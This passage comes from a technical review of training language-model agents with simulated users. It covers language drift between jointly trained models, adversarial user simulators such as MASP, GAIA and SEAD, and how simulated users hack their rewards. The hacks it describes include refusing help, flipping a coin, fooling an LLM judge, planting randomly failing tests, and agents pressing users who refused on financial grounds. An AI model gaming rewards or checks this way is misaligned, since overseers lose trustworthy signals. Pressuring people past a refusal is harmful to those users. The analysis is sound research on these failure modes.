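2. Train the teacher with its partner on the reward for a limited time.
3. Have the teacher write messages for many training examples.
4. Train the student to imitate those messages, again for a limited time, and let the student's partner adjust to the result.
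5. Repeat from the first step with the improved student.

The idea comes from research on how human languages pass between generations. A learner with little time picks up patterns that recur across many messages and misses most of the oddities. In most rounds, a standard language model assigned higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's.

In Lee and colleagues' translation game, ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. Periodic relearning raised German by 12.6 points with no loss of English, while freezing the first network raised German by only 5.3. Mixing in supervised training on human data at a low weight raised German by 11.8 points, but the English drifted. Higher weights preserved English slightly better than relearning did, but German scores were 0.9 to 3.6 points lower.

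If the teacher trains on the reward for too long, the student imitates a language that has already drifted. Lu and colleagues also tried stopping relearning after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continuing with the reward alone. The English then deteriorated sharply while the German kept improving, so relearning had held back the drift without removing its cause.

### Do large language models do this?

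Lee and colleagues' translators had a single layer of 256 units. A modern language model starts with a much stronger prior toward ordinary English, and GRPO usually adds a KL penalty. Both should slow drift, but the reward still doesn't depend on whether the messages are in English, just as it didn't in 2019.

Most of the new evidence comes from models that were prompted rather than trained. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), two models treated a fictional alien. One saw the symptoms and the other had the treatment manual, and every character they sent used a second of the patient's time. Pairs of strong commercial models wrote English when they had 2,000 seconds, but invented codes when they had 150 seconds and a chance to discuss each case afterwards. One GPT-5.4 pair used "@L12gA" for a gentle 12-second tone near all six of the alien's faces, starting from the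 left. The messages' average perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to an English language model, rose from 320 to 1,700. Without the discussions, pairs with 150 seconds mostly failed.

Two weaker open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B (the simulated user in Qian and colleagues' main training runs), did not invent codes under any of these conditions. But Llama could partly learn a code that a stronger model had invented, just by seeing it in use. A simulated user and an agent have no channel for discussing a code during training, but updates to their weights might let them develop one more slowly.

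Models can also understand each other better than people understand them, even when their messages contain no visible code. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs take turns describing abstract shapes for 50 rounds. Pairs of GPT-5 copies went from 56% correct in the first ten rounds to 99% in the last ten. Pairs of people went from 81% to 93%, while mixed pairs of a person and GPT-5 went only from 54% to about 70%. Telling GPT-5 to write short, humanlike descriptions made its messages as brief as people's, but mixed pairs still did clearly worse than pairs of people.

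The 99% may not be evidence of a private language. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 95% of rounds of a similar game and shared vocabulary in about 98% of turns. The researchers then spliced together rounds from different pairs that had described the same shape but never met, and the overlap was just as high. Among people, overlap mostly disappeared when the partners had no shared history. The models seem to have used the same words because they were copies of the same model. Jones and colleagues' pairs did improve quickly from a poor start, so they learned something by playing, but without a splicing test we can't tell whether what they learned was specific to the partner.

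An agent and a simulated user built from the same model may understand each other better than people understand either, even before any joint training. In that case, researchers who subtract human success from partner success would infer pragmatic drift where none has occurred, unless they also measure the gap before joint training.

Reinforcement learning can change how a single language model writes. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), a model trained using GRPO with a length penalty but no KL penalty chose the shorter of two equivalent grammatical forms over 98% of the time, whereas people vary their choice with the context. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) rewarded small models only for correct answers to maths problems, then had other models guess those answers from part of the written reasoning. For two of the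 three models, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Separate runs of those two models were also worse at following each other's reasoning, which suggests that they had drifted in different directions.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that a limit on drift limits the highest achievable reward. But their definition counts growing certainty about the right answer as drift, even when the reasoning stays readable. The theorem therefore doesn't mean that a readable agent must perform worse. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the constraints on English improved both scores.

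Few studies have measured drift in jointly trained pairs of large language models. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), which argues that cooperative training will make models' messages harder to read, still relies on Lee and colleagues' 2019 result. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to measuring drift. It proposes hypotheses about how agents' messages change during training, such as more treaty language and more explicit exchanges of favours. These are changes in bargaining style, and they don't show whether people and agents still interpret the messages the same way.

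The best hint of a private language is that Liu, Ou and colleagues' jointly trained agent did slightly better with its own training partner, though the difference is statistically uncertain. Pragmatic drift would produce this pattern, but so would the agent learning its partner's habits.

### Codes under an adversarial reward

With $R_U = -R_A$, the simulated customer gains nothing from a shared code. If the agent learns that "blue" means refund, it succeeds more often, the customer's reward falls, and training makes the customer less likely to say "blue".

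A purely adversarial customer creates the opposite problem from a private language, because it does best when its messages tell the agent nothing. Lowe and colleagues describe this outcome as a "babbling equilibrium", in which messages carry no information and the listener acts as if it had received no message. Cooperating networks that start from scratch need to escape this state, but it is ideal for the adversarial customer. If the customer has ten equally likely wishes, the agent can do no better than guess, and succeeds 10% of the time.

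The simulated customer can also look for messages that confuse this particular agent. Suppose the agent has learned to file an exchange whenever it reads the word "size". The customer then earns a reward by writing "The size is wrong, so please refund my card", which any shop assistant would understand. This exposes a real weakness, and training on it should help. But the customer earns the same reward for a string of odd words that confuses the agent and that no real customer would ever send. A KL penalty on the customer's messages penalizes the odd string much more than the ordinary sentence. It does little about a fluent sentence that would mislead people too, such as a request for an exchange from a customer whose assigned goal is a refund.

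## How is a simulated user trained to resist the agent?

Researchers who train a user to resist treat the conversation as a game between two learners. The players take turns, and each sees the messages so far plus some private information. In the jacket example, the customer knows the order number and how much patience is left, and the agent can look at the shop's database. If $\Delta_t$ is the progress the agent makes in turn $t$, the two sides try to maximise

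$$J_A = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \Delta_t\Big], \qquad J_U = -J_A$$

where $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes early progress count slightly more than late progress. The agent needs the policy that does best against the strongest possible resistance, as in the number-guessing game of Barlier and colleagues.

Barlier and colleagues could calculate that policy because their players had only a few moves. Nobody can calculate it for open conversation, so researchers train the two sides against each other and hope that the agent ends up near it. They also have to keep the simulated user from adopting empty strategies, such as never giving the order number. GAIA, an earlier system, lets the user choose only from a short list of ways to resist. MASP, from Liu, Zhang and colleagues, uses a second reward, for rational behaviour. With that reward, one side's gain no longer equals the other's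 loss, so Barlier's guarantee against the worst-case opponent no longer applies.

### A user with beliefs, desires and intentions

Liu and colleagues tested MASP on charity persuasion, emotional support, empathetic listening and price bargaining. They analysed the charity task most closely. It comes from Persuasion for Good, a collection of 1,017 conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate part of a small payment for doing the task to Save the Children.

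MASP gives the simulated user a mental state that changes during the conversation. Three short texts describe what the user believes, wants and intends to do. Three numbers measure the user's receptivity (0 to 1), confidence (0 to 1) and valence, or how positive the user feels (−1 to 1). The user model receives this state before it replies, but the agent never does.

To create training data, GPT-4o wrote such states for recorded conversations. Human raters checked 160 of them and rated their consistency with the conversation at about 4.6 out of 5 on average. Liu and colleagues then trained two estimators, a teacher and a student. The teacher reads the conversation, the task goal and the user's profile, if there is one. It is frozen before the game starts, and its estimates determine both players' rewards. The student reads only the conversation and gives the agent an estimate of the user's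 state.

This separation prevents the agent from gaining by changing the estimator that scores it, but the agent can still fool that estimator. If some phrase reliably makes the teacher rate the user as receptive, the agent can learn to use it whether or not it would move a real person. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that when a dataset has no user profiles, the two estimators also receive almost the same information.

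The agent receives the student's guess as text. A program searches a pool of users' initial states from the training data for the record most similar to that guess and puts it in the agent's prompt. Even late in a conversation, the agent therefore reads a description of how another user felt at the start of a different conversation.

### Progress from the user's own starting point

For each task, Liu and colleagues wrote one target state. In the charity task, it describes a user who trusts Save the Children and intends to donate now, with receptivity 1.0, confidence 0.8 and valence 0.5. A friendly user may begin close to this target and a suspicious one far away, so MASP measures each user's progress from where that user started:

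$$s_t = \frac{x_t^\top A\,g}{g^\top A\,g}, \qquad x_t = z_t - z_0, \qquad g = z^* - z_0$$

Here $z_0$, $z_t$ and $z^*$ are vectors for the initial, current and target states. The user has moved by $x_t$ so far and must move by $g$ in total to reach the target, and $A$ sets the weight of each coordinate. The formula omits a tiny constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero. Progress is 0 at the start and 1 at the target, and a change in an irrelevant direction adds nothing.

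The matrix $A$ is meant to keep the texts, which become long vectors, from outweighing the three numbers. It divides the texts' contribution by $3d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in one text vector and exceeds 1,000 in these models. But Liu and colleagues already scale every text vector to length 1, so even if all three vectors reversed direction, they would add at most $4/d$, or less than 0.004, to the squared distance. A rise in receptivity from 0.5 to 1.0 adds 0.25. If the code follows the published formulas, the reward depends almost entirely on receptivity, confidence and valence. The beliefs, desires and intentions affect training mainly because the models read them in their prompts.

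### One turn in numbers

The rewards for a turn are

$$r_A = w_{\text{prog}}\,\Delta s - w_{\text{inf}}\,\lVert \hat z - z \rVert_A^2$$

$$r_U = -w_{\text{prog}}\,\Delta s + w_{\text{rat}}\,q$$

where $\Delta s$ is the turn's progress and $\hat z$ is the student's guess at the true state $z$. A separate language model judges whether the user's reply was rational, which sets $q$ to 1 for yes, −1 for no and 0 for an unreadable verdict. In the charity task the weights are 1 for progress, 0.25 for the wrong guess and 0.5 for rationality.

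Suppose a user starts with receptivity 0.5, confidence 0.3 and valence 0, so each number is 0.5 short of its target. The agent explains what the charity does, and the user replies that it sounds worthwhile. The teacher now estimates 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Ignoring the texts, progress is

$$\Delta s = \frac{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5}{3 \times 0.5^2} = \frac{0.30}{0.75} = 0.40$$

Before the agent spoke, the student had guessed 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The squared error of these guesses is 0.08, which reduces the agent's reward by 0.02, to 0.38. The student makes the guesses, but the agent can reduce this penalty by asking questions that bring out what the user thinks.

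The user's reward depends on the judge's verdict as well as on the progress:

| The user's reply | Progress | Judged rational | Judged irrational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warms to the idea | 0.40 | +0.10 | −0.90 |
| Doesn't move | 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 |

The judge's instructions define a rational user as one who changes their mind when given a concrete and honest reason, and otherwise resists reasonably. If the agent has given a reason good enough that the judge would label a refusal irrational, the user scores 0.10 for warming to the idea and −0.50 for refusing. If the judge would accept either reply, the user scores 0.50 for refusing and 0.10 for warming to the idea. Human annotators agreed with the judge's verdicts on 91.8% of 425 turns.

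Over a whole conversation, the rationality reward can outweigh the progress penalty. The penalty totals about 1 for a fully persuaded user, while each rational reply earns 0.5. In testing, conversations end at success or after eight exchanges. If training conversations end the same way, a user who is fully persuaded in two turns earns a total of about 0, while one who raises eight reasonable objections earns about 3.6 after discounting. The best strategy is to keep raising reasonable objections, which makes the simulated user useful for training the agent but unlike a typical person.

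### Taking turns to learn

The training schedule resembles Liu and Lane's. The agent and the user first learn to imitate people in the recorded conversations, then take turns learning, starting with the agent. At the end of each round, Liu and colleagues retrain the student on a mix of the new conversations and real ones so that it doesn't adapt only to the current game. The charity run had 100 rounds of 80 conversations each.

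The updates use GRPO but compare individual replies rather than whole conversations, in groups of eight. Each reply gets credit for the discounted rewards that follow it. A KL penalty keeps both players near their imitation-trained versions.

Over the three rounds that Liu and colleagues report, the agent's success rate against the current simulated user rose from 45% to 71%, so the user was not keeping up with the agent. On held-out conversations, the agent's success rate rose from 43% to 56%.

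### How much did the resisting user contribute?

In the main test, agents built on Qwen3-4B had 99 conversations each with a "soft" user and a "hard" one. The soft user had learned only by imitation, while the hard user had been trained by self-play to resist. A conversation succeeded if GPT-3.5 judged within eight exchanges that the user had decided to donate.

A user may also give in for no reason. To exclude such cases, Liu and colleagues introduced rationality-constrained success, which counts a success only if the average of $q$ up to that point is at least 0.70. One irrational reply disqualifies any success reached in six turns or fewer.

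At test time, MASP's agent also has a scaffold written for the charity task. It includes an opening routine that introduces the subject and finds out the user's views, and a prompt to ask for the donation when the moment seems right. The "planner-only" baseline has this scaffold but no self-play.

| Agent | Soft user | Hard user | Hard user, rational successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 61.6% | 57.6% | 45.5% |
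| Scaffold without self-play (planner-only) | 67.7% | 61.6% | 38.4% |
| Self-play without the scaffold | 60.6% | 62.6% | 39.4% |
| Self-play with the scaffold (full MASP) | 85.9% | 78.8% | 56.6% |

With the hard user, full MASP succeeded 21 points more often than imitation alone and 17 points more often than planner-only. But without the scaffold, the agent that had trained against a resisting user did little better than one that had only imitated people. It had five more successes out of 99 with the hard user and one fewer with the soft user, and fewer of its successes with the hard user passed the rationality test. The large gain appeared only when self-play and the scaffold were combined. The agent may have learned to make better use of a script for this one task, which is a narrower skill than handling difficult people. (The imitation agent also generated its replies with more randomness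 than MASP and planner-only did, which could explain some of the difference.)

The opening routine mattered most for rational successes. Without it, the agent asked for a commitment earlier and still succeeded 72.7% of the time with the hard user, but its rational successes fell from 56.6% to 28.3%.

Liu and colleagues calculated 95% intervals by resampling the 99 conversations. The interval for the gain in success was 5 to 29 points over planner-only and 9 to 33 points over imitation. The interval for the gain in rational successes over imitation was −2 to 24 points, so that gain could be zero. These intervals don't include variation between training runs, because there was only one run.

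The choice of hard user also favours MASP, because only MASP's agent had trained with that user. But MASP led planner-only by a similar margin, 18 points, against the soft user, so familiarity with the hard user probably doesn't explain most of the lead. The similar margins also mean that training against resistance gave no extra advantage when the user resisted.

Liu and colleagues also used a third simulator, which they don't describe, and they report only the average and worst results across all three. The worst success rates, which come from different simulators, were 73.7% for MASP, 61.6% for planner-only and 54.5% for imitation. If the soft and hard users are two of the three, as the figures suggest, the averages imply success rates on the third simulator of 73.7% for MASP, 68.7% for planner-only and 54.5% for imitation. MASP's lead over planner-only was then five conversations out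 of 99, which could easily be chance. Its lead in rational successes was larger, at about 14 points.

A smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, gained more from the full method. It succeeded with the hard user 62.6% of the time, compared with 36.4% for planner-only and 35.4% for imitation. This model was not run without the scaffold, so the contribution of self-play is unknown.

### When the adversarial user was easier

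In the bargaining task, the agent is the buyer and the simulated user is the seller. A deal counts as a success if the price is no higher than the seller's target. Adversarial training produced a seller that was easier to deal with than the imitation-trained one, so Liu and colleagues swapped the labels and called the adversarial seller "soft".

The buyer's improvement can't explain this, because the imitation-only buyer, which had never trained with either seller, succeeded more often with the adversarial seller (64.6%) than with the imitation-trained one (55.8%). The adversarial seller also gave in less rationally. The MASP buyer succeeded in 68.9% of its conversations with that seller, but only 7.3% were rational successes, compared with 62.1% and 25.9% for the imitation-trained seller.

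The appendix gives a likely reason. The weight on rationality was 0.5 in the charity task and zero in the other three, so only the charity task rewarded the "rational resistance" that MASP is supposed to teach. The bargaining seller earned its reward just by keeping its estimated progress low. That estimate depended on the three mood scores and hardly at all on the price, so a seller could do well by sounding cold and reluctant while accepting the offer. Liu and colleagues don't test this explanation or report a charity run without the rationality reward, which would show how much that reward contributed.

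The emotional-support results also provide little evidence about resistance, because almost every agent with the scaffold could make the user feel somewhat better, which the judge counted as a success. MASP's 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 99% of conversations with the imitation-trained user and 100% with the adversarial one, while planner-only reached 97% and 98%.

### GAIA and its list of strategies

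GAIA, introduced in *Battling against Tough Resister* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), restricts what the user can do instead of adding a reward for rationality. Each side has a small planner that picks a strategy, such as questioning the charity's credibility or pleading personal hardship. A language model that isn't trained further then writes a sentence to match. In the charity task, the persuader has 11 strategies and the resister has eight. The persuader also uses a language model's guess about the resister's emotion, goal and next action, much as MASP's agent uses the student estimate.

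The simulated user can't drift into gibberish or a private code, because training changes only the planners and not the model that writes its sentences. It also can't discover any kind of resistance that the researchers didn't list.

The simulated user, or resister, receives the negative of the reward given to the agent, or persuader. In the charity task, the persuader gets 1 for a donation and −1 for a failure, and loses 0.1 per turn, so the resister gains by refusing to donate and by prolonging the conversation. The persuader trains against a pool of resisters, some of which were saved at different stages of imitation learning.

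Wang, Tian and colleagues stop training when the game is close to a Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing alone. If $V(\pi,\mu)$ is the persuader's expected reward with policy $\pi$ against resister $\mu$, their condition for the final pair $(\pi_\epsilon, \mu_\epsilon)$ is

$$V(\pi, \mu_\epsilon) - \epsilon \;\le\; V(\pi_\epsilon, \mu_\epsilon) \;\le\; V(\pi_\epsilon, \mu) + \epsilon \quad \text{for all } \pi, \mu$$

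Training stops when neither side can improve the value $V$ in its favor by more than $\epsilon$ after training alone for a while. With $V = 0.40$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, for example, extra training for the persuader must not raise the value above 0.45, and extra training for the resister must not push it below 0.35. This extra training may not find every improvement, so a better resister may still exist, particularly outside the list of strategies.

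They also offer a proof that a more varied set of resisters raises the persuader's worst-case result. But one step of the proof assumes that the worst-case reward is proportional to the variety of the resisters, which is nearly the conclusion.

The main tests used a prompted resister without a planner. GAIA succeeded in 69.3% of bargaining conversations, 64.3% of conversations with an author of hate speech and 56.2% of charity conversations. It beat the strongest competitor, TRIP, by between 3.4 and 4.2 percentage points. TRIP, from *Strength Lies in Differences!* (2024), trains an agent with a varied population of simulated users. The charity test had only 50 cases, so a lead of 3.4 points there amounts to fewer than two conversations.

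GAIA's ablation is better evidence than MASP's of whether a learning opponent helps. When the resister had no planner during training, the persuader's success fell by 5.7 points in bargaining and 5.1 points in the hate-speech task. But removing the planner removed both the resister's strategies and its learning, so a resister with a fixed planner might have been nearly as useful.

GAIA's lead over TRIP grew from 2.6 points with weak resisters to 5.1 with tough ones, while its own success rate fell from 60.3% to 49.2%. Wang, Tian and colleagues rated a resister as tougher the more accurately its planner predicted the strategies in recorded conversations. The falling success rates suggest that this measure tracks how hard a resister is to persuade, although a resister that imitates people accurately isn't necessarily stubborn.

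Unlike MASP's agents, GAIA was also tested with people. Five annotators bargained with GAIA, TRIP and an older planner called PPDPP over the full bargaining test set, and five other volunteers judged the results. GAIA succeeded 59% of the time, TRIP 54% and PPDPP 48%. With the simulated resister they had scored 69%, 66% and 62%, so all three did worse with people but ranked in the same order. The test set has only 188 cases, so GAIA's five-point lead over TRIP could be due to chance.

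### Persuasion rewards the agent for overcoming a refusal

A person who can't spare the money has a good reason not to donate, and a considerate agent would accept their refusal. In MASP, accepting a refusal brings the agent no progress and counts as a failure, so training pushes the agent to find another way to ask.

Of the 21 failed conversations with the hard charity user, 20 contained at least three refusals. Liu and colleagues found repeated pressure in ten, financial constraints in eight and unanswered questions about trust or information in five, with some conversations in more than one category. In some cases the agent kept asking after the user had clearly refused for financial reasons. Liu and colleagues recommend that the agent give more information or end the conversation respectfully when the user's receptivity is low, but the agent's reward includes nothing for a respectful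 ending.

The failure analysis identifies only pressure that didn't work. Pressure that ended in a donation counts as a success, and the rationality test might not exclude it, because the judge rates the user's reply and not the agent's conduct.

A simulated customer can also put up realistic resistance without a reward for blocking the agent. Wang, Cai and colleagues trained a car salesperson and a customer together with separate rewards, and rewarded the customer for realistic behaviour and sensible decisions. The salesperson tried to get permission to add the customer on the messaging service WeChat. In tests, the customer was played by GPT-5.5, which had no part in training. The salesperson got permission in at least one of three calls for 89.6% of customer profiles, compared with 84.6% for the best agent trained against frozen customers. When the salesperson and customer shared one reward,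 the figure fell to 38.0%, as the two settled into patterns that raised their reward without improving the sales calls.

### Resistance in a shop

Real customers can be difficult, for example by leaving out the order number, changing the subject or losing patience, but they rarely try to prevent their own refund. Sometimes they also ask for something they shouldn't get. If a customer insists on a refund for a jacket that arrived 40 days ago, too late to return, the agent succeeds by politely refusing. A reward based simply on progress towards what the customer wants would have the wrong sign in that conversation.

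Perhaps for this reason, difficult users for tool-using agents have mostly been created by prompting. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) has GPT-4.1-mini ask for services the agent doesn't offer, wander off topic, and become impatient when the agent reports a failure or is slow to act once it has all the information it needs. The simulator still has to convey the customer's goal, but it doesn't become more difficult as the agent learns. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trains agents with users who volunteer less information, partly on τ²-bench's retail tasks. It uses retail because the customer there has no tools and so can't complete the task for the agent.

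*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) optimises an adversarial user, but to test agents rather than train them. It checks that the user stays natural and consistent and keeps pursuing the assigned goal, so that a failure can be attributed to the agent. *Tool-R0* (2026) trains both a tool-using agent and its counterpart, but the counterpart generates tasks instead of holding a conversation.

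*EAU* can make a simulated user more difficult during training by editing the rules for what the user reveals. The documented controls allow an edit that increases difficulty only if the agent's recent success rate has reached 80%. On τ²-bench, a 4-billion-parameter agent averaged 21.5% with the full system and 18.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning. The system also changed rewards and training settings, so the three-point gain can't be attributed specifically to the more difficult user.

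*One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (Yu, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to joint training with tools. It trains an agent together with a population of simulators, using Persuasion for Good and τ²-bench. It reports up to 14% more success with held-out simulators than after training with a single simulator, and a similar gain with real users. The simulators also learn, but the purpose is to stop the agent from overfitting to one user's habits, not to make the users resist.

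## How does an adversarial simulated user cheat on its own reward?

A simulated customer that earns a reward whenever the agent fails can search for the agent's weak points, but refusing to be helped is much easier to learn. Refusal works because the customer controls much of the outcome of a service conversation. The jacket refund, for example, needs an order number and a clear yes, which only the customer can supply. Dai and colleagues call this an "unfair adversarial game". Refusing help to earn the reward is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through behaviour that its designers didn't want.

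### Why refusing always works

Suppose the customer trains with GRPO on $R_U = -R_A$, and the agent already handles refunds well. In a group of eight conversations, the customer gets the refund seven times and hangs up once by chance. Its rewards are −1 seven times and 0 once, so the hang-up has an advantage of 2.47 and the other conversations have −0.35 each. The update makes hanging up more likely. The problem gets worse as the agent improves, because the customer finds fewer real mistakes and hang-ups account for a larger share of the customer's rewards.

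Once the customer hangs up in all eight conversations, a courteous agent gets the same score as a rude one, and every advantage is zero for both the agent and the customer. Only the KL penalty then pulls the customer back towards its original behaviour. Liu and colleagues added MASP's rationality reward to prevent both this and the opposite extreme, a user that always agrees.

### Six invalid wins

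Hanging up is one of several ways for the customer to make the agent fail without testing its skill.

| Invalid win | What the jacket customer does |
|---|---|
| Hanging up | Ends the chat as soon as the agent asks for the order number |
| Withholding information | Answers every request for the number with "You should have that" |
| Changing the goal | Agrees to an exchange, although the assigned goal is a refund |
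| Asking for the impossible | Accepts only a refund to a card that didn't pay for the jacket |
| Writing nonsense | Sends "4127 the the unjacket blue" |
| Deceiving the judge | Writes long, polite objections that a language model rates as reasonable, and never says yes |

Some of these faults appear without any adversarial training. *EAU* describes prompted simulators that drift from their persona or change their intent, and training tasks that no agent could complete. An adversarial reward reinforces the faults that make the agent fail, so they become more frequent.

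Withholding can be hard to spot. A simulated customer might give the order number and delivery date promptly but never confirm the return. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* instructs its validity judge to penalise "revealing goal slots while avoiding realistic progress", where a slot is a detail such as the order number. Ordinary hesitation can look similar. About 14% of the adversarial instructions its method found for τ-bench tell the customer to change or withhold their intent just before committing. It is believable for a customer to hesitate once over an 80-dollar refund, but not to keep hesitating until the agent runs out of turns.

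Requests can also become impossible gradually. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), one language model wrote instructions as a "challenger" and followed them as a "solver". The challenger received a higher reward when the solver's answers scored worse. After 500 training rounds, it generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones in project-based learning. After 1,000, it generated a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. The second request is harder, but the solver's answer to it shows little about how well it follows instructions people would really give.

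In the same experiments, Kuba and colleagues used a KL penalty to stop the challenger from writing meaningless strings, but some runs still degenerated. In the example they describe, the fault was in the solver, which answered most requests in Python because one reward model scored such answers highly. They then added a quality score to the rewards of both the solver and the challenger, and found that training could continue without breaking down. The quality score made little difference on the final benchmark, where the version trained with it won 40.6% of comparisons against the original model, compared with 40.1% for the version trained without it.

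A simulator can learn to fool a judge even when nobody rewards it for making an agent fail. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), simulators trained on the verdicts of a 3-billion-parameter judge wrote overlong replies, repeated recent turns word for word, and put several alternative answers in parentheses. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of these tricks but introduced others. Claude 4.5 Opus was harder to fool but cost too much to use in training. A program that checks the shop's database can score the refund without this problem, but a language model usually has to judge whether the customer behaved sensibly.

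### A coin flip earns full marks

The reward for intermediate difficulty, $R_U = p(1-p)$, removes the customer's incentive to refuse everything, because the customer scores zero if the agent always fails. But the customer can still cheat by flipping a coin before the conversation starts to decide whether to confirm the return. The agent's success rate $p$ is then 1/2 however well the agent behaves, and the customer gets 1/4, the highest possible score.

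An honest customer can also earn 1/4, but only for a while. If the agent learns to satisfy that customer 90% of the time, the reward falls to 0.09. The coin-flipper earns 1/4 with every future version of the agent, so no honest strategy can do better.

For the agent, the result is pure noise. In a group of four conversations with two heads and two tails, GRPO gives the two successes an advantage of 0.87 each and the two failures −0.87. If the agent was rude in a conversation where the coin came up heads, the update makes rudeness more likely. Because the coin is independent of everything the agent wrote, these pushes cancel on average:

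$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)\big] = \mathbb{E}[A_i]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)\big] = 0$$

Here $\tau_i$ is what the agent wrote in conversation $i$, and $\theta$ is the agent's weights. Each individual update still moves the weights, so the agent drifts randomly. In this way, a simulated user that flips a coin is worse than one that always refuses, which leaves the agent unchanged. The coin-flipping user is also harder to detect, because almost every group contains both successes and failures, as a developer watching the training statistics would hope.

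*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses the same exploit in programming, where a challenger plants bugs and a solver repairs them. If the challenger may write the tests, it can write one that passes at random. If the rules forbid randomness, it can write a test that passes or fails the solver's code based on a number computed from the code's text. If the tests are fixed, it can hide a random failure in the program and scramble the code until the solver can't find it. A simulated customer could get round a ban on randomness similarly, for instance by confirming only when the agent's last message has an even number of words.

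Moving the target success rate away from 50% doesn't prevent this exploit. If $s$ is the observed success rate and the challenger earns $s^a(1-s)^b$, its best target is roughly $a/(a+b)$, and a biased coin can produce any such rate. The reward in the programming system peaks at a success rate of about 20% when the solver makes eight attempts. The exploit is theoretical, and according to the analysis, a challenger unaware of its own training might never find it.

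The analysis also describes a "tunnel-vision" challenger, which adjusts difficulty in only one way. For example, a simulated customer might return several items at once to an agent that handles each item correctly 90% of the time. The agent gets everything right 53% of the time with six items and 48% with seven. When its accuracy per item rises to 95%, the customer can bring the overall success rate back to about 50% by returning 13 or 14 items. The agent's skill does affect the result here, so the agent learns something, but mostly about handling long lists.

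Experiments on reasoning problems suggest that aiming for intermediate difficulty can work when the challenger has less control over the outcome. *SPICE* (2025) compared several rewards for a model that sets problems. Rewarding it only for the solver's failures led to an overall score of 40.7, while rewarding it for the variance of the solver's results, which is $p(1-p)$ for pass-or-fail results with success rate $p$, led to 44.9. But in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a reward that peaked at 50% success reduced final accuracy by 2%. A simulated customer has more control than a model that sets maths problems with fixed answers, because the customer can decide at the last moment whether to say yes.

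### SEAD separates choosing the customer from playing the customer

Dai and colleagues at the Chinese delivery and services company Meituan published SEAD in February 2026. SEAD doesn't let the part of the user that adapts make that last-moment decision. Its agent phones restaurant owners to persuade them to join a promotion. A profile controller chooses what kind of owner will answer, and a separate role-play model speaks for the owner. Only the controller adapts to the agent's progress, while the role-play model's weights stay frozen.

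A profile sets the owner's starting cooperation (five levels), emotion (four) and trust (six), which gives 120 possible starting states. It also includes habits such as asking whether the caller is an AI, worrying about the cost or losing concentration. The researchers drew these from more than 100,000 real calls. Training repeats four steps:

1. The controller draws a batch of 60 profiles, at random in the first round.
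2. The role-play model acts out each profile in a call with the agent. The owner's cooperation, emotion and trust change with the agent's behaviour, and the call ends with a yes, a refusal or the fifteenth turn.
3. The agent gets a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 otherwise, and GRPO updates its weights.
4. The controller recalculates the completion rate, meaning the share of calls that end in a yes, for each starting state and uses these rates to draw the next batch.

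Dai and colleagues compare the controller's job to betting. The controller has to pick an owner whom the agent will persuade about half the time. It can't influence the result once the call begins, so it can't reach that rate by choosing the outcome at random at the end. The agent, the role-play model and the controller all use Qwen2.5-14B, and leaving the role-play model untrained also halves the GPU memory needed.

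The controller draws a profile with a probability proportional to

$$1 - |\mathrm{CR} - 0.5|$$

where CR is the completion rate. This is a mild preference. An ideal profile, with a rate of 0.5, has a weight of 1, while a profile with which the agent always fails still has a weight of 0.5. The same is true of one with which it always succeeds. The controller therefore favours ideal profiles over hopeless ones by only two to one. If the 120 starting states were divided equally into hopeless, ideal and trivial ones, random sampling would spend a third of the calls on the ideal states, and this rule would spend half.

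R-Zero, a system in which a model sets problems for itself, uses a steeper formula, which *Learning What to Practice* (2026) gives as $1 - 2|p_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}|$. Here $p_1$ is the share of the solver's answers that match its most common answer. Applied to SEAD's completion rates, this formula would assign no calls to hopeless or trivial profiles. Each batch would be more informative, but the controller would never detect that a once hopeless owner had become persuadable. SEAD's milder rule can detect this change because it still assigns some calls to those profiles.

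### Most of the gain came from leaving the user alone

Dai and colleagues trained the agent in four ways, which lets us separate the effect of freezing the user from that of adapting the profiles.

| Training | Completion rate |
|---|---|
| None (the original 14-billion-parameter model) | 38.7% |
| Role-play model trained adversarially alongside the agent | 35.2% |
| Role-play model frozen | 47.7% |
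| Frozen, with profiles sampled at random | 50.2% |
| Frozen, with profiles adapted to the agent (full SEAD) | 52.0% |

The agent trained with an adversarial user did no better than one with no reinforcement learning. Dai and colleagues report that the trained user accepted or rejected offers whatever the agent said, pushing the success rate towards 50%. This is simulator collapse, in which difficulty has become arbitrary. On a humanness scale from 0 to 5, the trained user scored 3.3, while the frozen user scored 4.7 in both runs with profile sampling.

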